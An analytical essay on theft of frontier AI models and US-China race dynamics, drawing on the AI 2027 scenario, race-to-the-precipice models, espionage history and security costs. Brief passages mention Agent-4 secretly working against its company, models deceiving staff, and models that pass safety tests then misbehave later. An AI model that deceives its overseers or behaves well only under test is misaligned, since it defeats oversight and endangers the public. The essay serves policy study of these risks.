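China has fewer chips, so even with Agent-2 it advances at only half OpenBrain's pace. A remaining spy tells China about the design of the next model, and by August China is two months behind. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and asks to stop using it. Others object that a pause could give China the lead. The story then splits into one ending where the company races on and humans lose control of AI, and another where it slows down and humans keep control.

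In this story, OpenBrain builds the dangerous model, Agent-4, itself, so the theft doesn't create it. The theft does give people who want to continue a stronger argument for doing so. They might have made the same argument anyway, because China was only about six months behind before the theft.

One of the people who wrote the forecast has since said that they had not explored sabotage enough, and that if attacking AI projects is easier than defending them, both countries could progress much more slowly than in the forecast. A researcher who had commented on a draft came to think that China would probably have stolen a later model too, because models were getting smaller, so limits on outgoing data would protect them less.

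In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. In the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A stolen training method would be worth little in that world, because anyone could read about it.

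### How much of the lead a thief takes

Suppose a rival is 6 months behind on the day it gets a stolen model running. The model was the leader's best when the rival stole it 2 months earlier, so the gap falls from 6 months to 2. What happens next depends on how fast the rival can improve the model. If it progresses at a fraction r of the leader's speed, then after t months:

**Gap = starting gap + t × (1 − r)**

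The table uses an r of 0.7, which might reflect a shortage of chips. The last column is the gap divided by r, which is how long the leader could then stop all its work before the rival caught up.

| Case | Starting gap | Rival's speed | Gap after a year | Possible stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 months | 0.7 | 9.6 months | 13.7 months |
| Theft | 2 months | 0.7 | 5.6 months | 8 months |
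| Theft that also speeds up the rival's research by half | 2 months | 1.05 | 1.4 months | 1.3 months |

If the stolen model doesn't change the rival's research speed, the rival gains 4 months once, and then the leader's lead starts growing again. If the model makes the rival's researchers 50% faster, the rival becomes slightly faster than the leader and continues to close the gap. The model's ability to speed up research therefore matters more than how good it is on the day of the theft.

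The one-half figure comes from *AI 2027*, which estimates that stealing the earlier Agent-1 would have made China's research nearly 50 percent faster. That is probably too high for a rival that already has good models, since the stolen model would replace one that is only slightly worse. Stealing algorithmic insights could also raise r. RAND warns that such a theft could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries".

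Months are also a poor measure of a lead when progress is accelerating. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research on algorithms speeds up from ten to 25 times its ordinary pace between June and August 2027. China is two months behind that August, which equals roughly two to four years of research at the ordinary pace. That difference in ability might matter to a general, but a safety researcher who needs to run a long experiment still has only two months.

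### Whether the lost months would have gone to safety

A shorter lead makes AI more dangerous only if the leader would have used the extra time for safety. In the example, the leader could stop for up to 13.7 months without the theft and up to 8 months after it. If making the next model safe takes ten months, the leader has enough time only without the theft. If it takes three months, the leader has enough time in both cases, unless the stolen model also speeds up the rival. If it takes five years, the leader doesn't have enough time in either case.

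In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a country can't get enough time just by guarding its secrets and needs an agreement with its rivals. A theft would still matter, but mainly because it could make that agreement harder to reach.

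The leader also might not slow down at all. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to give it up voluntarily. On that view, a leader that is robbed loses power and money, but little time that it would have spent on safety.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) makes a related argument against giving up regulation to stay ahead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that such a temporary advantage isn't worth giving up permanent safety. A few points on a test are hard to convert into months, and the leading developers now keep stronger models to themselves. But his argument also applies to theft. If a lead will disappear within months anyway, theft can end it only a few months early.

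### A model without its safeguards

A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account, but none of these protections works on a stolen copy. In *AI 2027*, the model Agent-3-mini could help an amateur design a biological weapon but is very hard to trick into doing so. The scenario's American government is therefore fairly relaxed about selling access to the model and very worried about terrorists getting the weights.

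A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it from terrorists, so this danger depends on who the thief is. But the state must then protect its copy, and its security may be worse than the developer's. The copy may also have faults that nobody has found. If the developer later discovered that the model had been deceiving the developer's staff, it could withdraw its own copies but not the thief's. It might not want to warn the thief, since a warning would reveal what it knew about the theft and help a rival fix the model.

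Open-weight models limit how much a theft can add to AI risk, because anyone can already download them and remove many of their safeguards. A criminal who steals a closed model therefore gains only the abilities that open-weight models lack, and only until an open-weight model catches up. If catching up would take eight months, the theft brings the danger forward by eight months.

Eight months can still matter. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can let the makers of important software use it first and fix the flaws it finds. A theft would give attackers the model before those fixes were finished. The best Chinese open-weight model did much worse than the best American models in the simulated company attack described earlier, so the interval was still worth protecting in 2026.

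Good free models also weaken the commercial reasons for stealing. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the US bet on the most advanced models may be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. A company that can adapt a free model may not need a slightly better stolen one. Dean thought that free models close to the best would also make developers less concerned about security. Less concern is reasonable as long as the free models stay close, but if the gap grew, developers would already be used to weak security.

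### Why close races may be dangerous

A theft usually makes a race closer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why that might be dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s for the winning team.

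Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. If e is 1, they consider another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing less than s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The team behind will therefore cut its safety and overtake whenever s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The most safety the leader can afford is:

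**s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1**

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If a theft halves the lead, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. If the victim's anger also raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a theft can raise the risk by both shrinking the lead and increasing enmity.

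Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. A theft could add a team if it let a country with plenty of chips but no good model join the race.

The model assumes that all safety work slows a team down, but some doesn't, because a developer also needs its AI to be reliable to sell it or use it for research. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas several companies and countries may end up with powerful AI at about the same time. It is better at showing why teams in a close race are tempted to cheat than at predicting how much they will.

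### When a wide gap is worse

A lead doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when a country would use a risky new technology before learning how to make it safe. The country behind uses the technology only if it catches up, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or it isn't very capable. But if the rivals are very hostile and the country behind is capable, it may take the risk because it has fallen too far behind.

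Using the same values as before, suppose enmity is 0.9, so that losing is worth 0.1 to the country behind. If it rushes out an unsafe system with a 60 percent chance of disaster and otherwise wins, the gamble is worth 0.4, so it will prefer to gamble, although everyone else would be much safer if it lost. If it were only slightly behind, it might have a good chance of winning with a safe system and would have more to lose by rushing.

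A theft could therefore make a desperate country more patient, but this is a weak reason to welcome theft. A country desperate enough to gamble would have to be calm enough to slow down once it had the stolen AI model. The leader would also have to accept its smaller lead without speeding up, and the model of close races suggests it would not.

A leader could share some knowledge with its rival instead of waiting for the rival to steal it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country behind gives up a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. Theft can undermine the bargain, because the country behind won't give up anything for knowledge it can steal.

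### Could spying make rivals safer?

Countries also spy to find out what their rivals have, and some people think this could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that countries will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them with AI. They might start with cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. This deterrence depends on spying, because a country can't threaten a project it doesn't know about.

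The Cold War offers some support. In the 1960s American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the Americans had feared. In 1967 President Johnson said privately that the United States had been "building things we didn't need to build". In 1972 the two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites when these were checking compliance with arms agreements, because each had decided it was safer if the other could see its missiles.

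Learning that a rival is behind doesn't always slow a race. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany was not close to having one, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models what happens when countries learn about each other's abilities. They may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information was safer than private information in the model, except in races where a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

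Armstrong and colleagues had found that more information increased the danger. In their model the leading team always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that information was dangerous in that kind of race, so the two findings are consistent. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think a small lead in AI could be decisive. If they are right, spying is more likely to make rivals reckless than to calm them.

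There is also the practical objection that a spy who learns how good a model is may be able to steal it, whereas a satellite can count missiles without helping anyone to build one. The same access could be used for sabotage. The Cipher Brief mentions experiments in which researchers made models that passed safety tests and misbehaved later. A developer that finds an intruder in its systems can't easily tell whether the intruder came to look, copy or tamper, and its government may assume the worst.

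In *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on China's AI project after the theft, but the project has already cut its outside connections and suffers no serious damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. China later tries to negotiate limits on AI, but the Americans aren't interested.

Rivals can also share information openly. Amodei welcomed the hotline that the United States has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets a government ask about something alarming before retaliating, but it won't replace spying, because each country learns only what the other chooses to report.

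### Defences and their costs

Many defences work against any thief. If a data centre can send out data only slowly, a Chinese spy, a Russian hacker and an angry employee all need much longer to take a model. Limiting outgoing data, giving fewer people access and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions don't require guessing who is disloyal. These measures also do little to make a rival feel threatened.

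Companies will probably spend too little on such defences if left alone. Nevo gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*: a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner made the same point and argued that the United States would be better off if every developer worked at 90 percent of its speed than if they all lost their secrets. This is a good case for applying the same rules to all leading developers.

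The defences also take time to build. Dean estimated that even a government that made it a top priority would need about 12 months to take a developer from security level 3 to level 5. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a post from 6 December, argues that the United States should not let its developers push AI further until they can withstand state hackers. If that meant stopping all research for a year, a rival working at 0.7 of the leader's speed would make 8.4 months of progress and wipe out a six-month lead. Developers can continue some research while they improve their security, so they need not lose a full year of progress. But a country that waits until its model is worth stealing will have to choose between a long delay and a high risk of theft.

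Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Outside researchers can't find faults in a model they have never heard of. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells only a small group what Agent-2 can do and doesn't inform Britain's AI safety institute. New security clearances push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, because the government fears they will talk to the press. The public learns only from a leaked memo that Agent-4 may be dangerous. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing its safety research and test results while keeping its weights and most valuable methods secret. But some safety research also shows how to make a model more capable.

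### Suspecting people by nationality

The clearances in *AI 2027* also remove some employees who aren't American. They miss the one remaining spy, who isn't Chinese.

The United States has made a similar mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government took away his security clearance because it believed he had been a communist. It never showed that he had spied. Officials stopped him from leaving the country and kept him under partial house arrest until 1955, when they let him go to China after negotiations over American prisoners. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead China's missile programme.

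In 2018 the US Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and other threats from China. Some cases were serious, such as that of Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who tried to recruit a GE Aviation engineer. Prosecutors also charged academics with failing to declare Chinese funding. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, though some cases were still open. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country.

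Such a policy would be especially harmful in AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are Chinese and five are spies. Even if all five spies were Chinese, the other 395 Chinese researchers would be innocent. If the developer drove many of them away, some would legally take what they knew to its rivals, as Qian did.

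Intelligence services recruit through family ties and threats to relatives abroad, so a developer can't completely ignore a person's circumstances. It can offer to help employees who come under pressure, and check everyone with access to the most valuable secrets. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born British citizen and Ted Hall was an American, so a rule against Russians would have excluded neither of them.

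### Was Anthropic's delay worth it?

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by six weeks, a rare case of a leading developer giving up time partly for security. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

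The delay may set AI progress back by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic continued its other research. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. That is disappointing for anyone who wanted AI to slow down, but it means the delay improves security with little loss of progress.

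In the earlier example, a theft shortened the leader's lead by 4 months. If the delay really set progress back six weeks, about 1.4 months, it would have to reduce the chance of such a theft by about 35 percentage points to be worthwhile on those grounds alone. If it set progress back two and a half days, a reduction of about 2 points would be enough. Six weeks of work could plausibly achieve the smaller reduction but probably not the larger one.

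This calculation leaves out the work on alignment, which was the other reason for the delay. It also treats the American lead as if it belonged to Anthropic. If OpenAI or Google is about as advanced, the United States loses almost nothing when Anthropic waits, but a thief who can't get into Anthropic may steal from that company instead.
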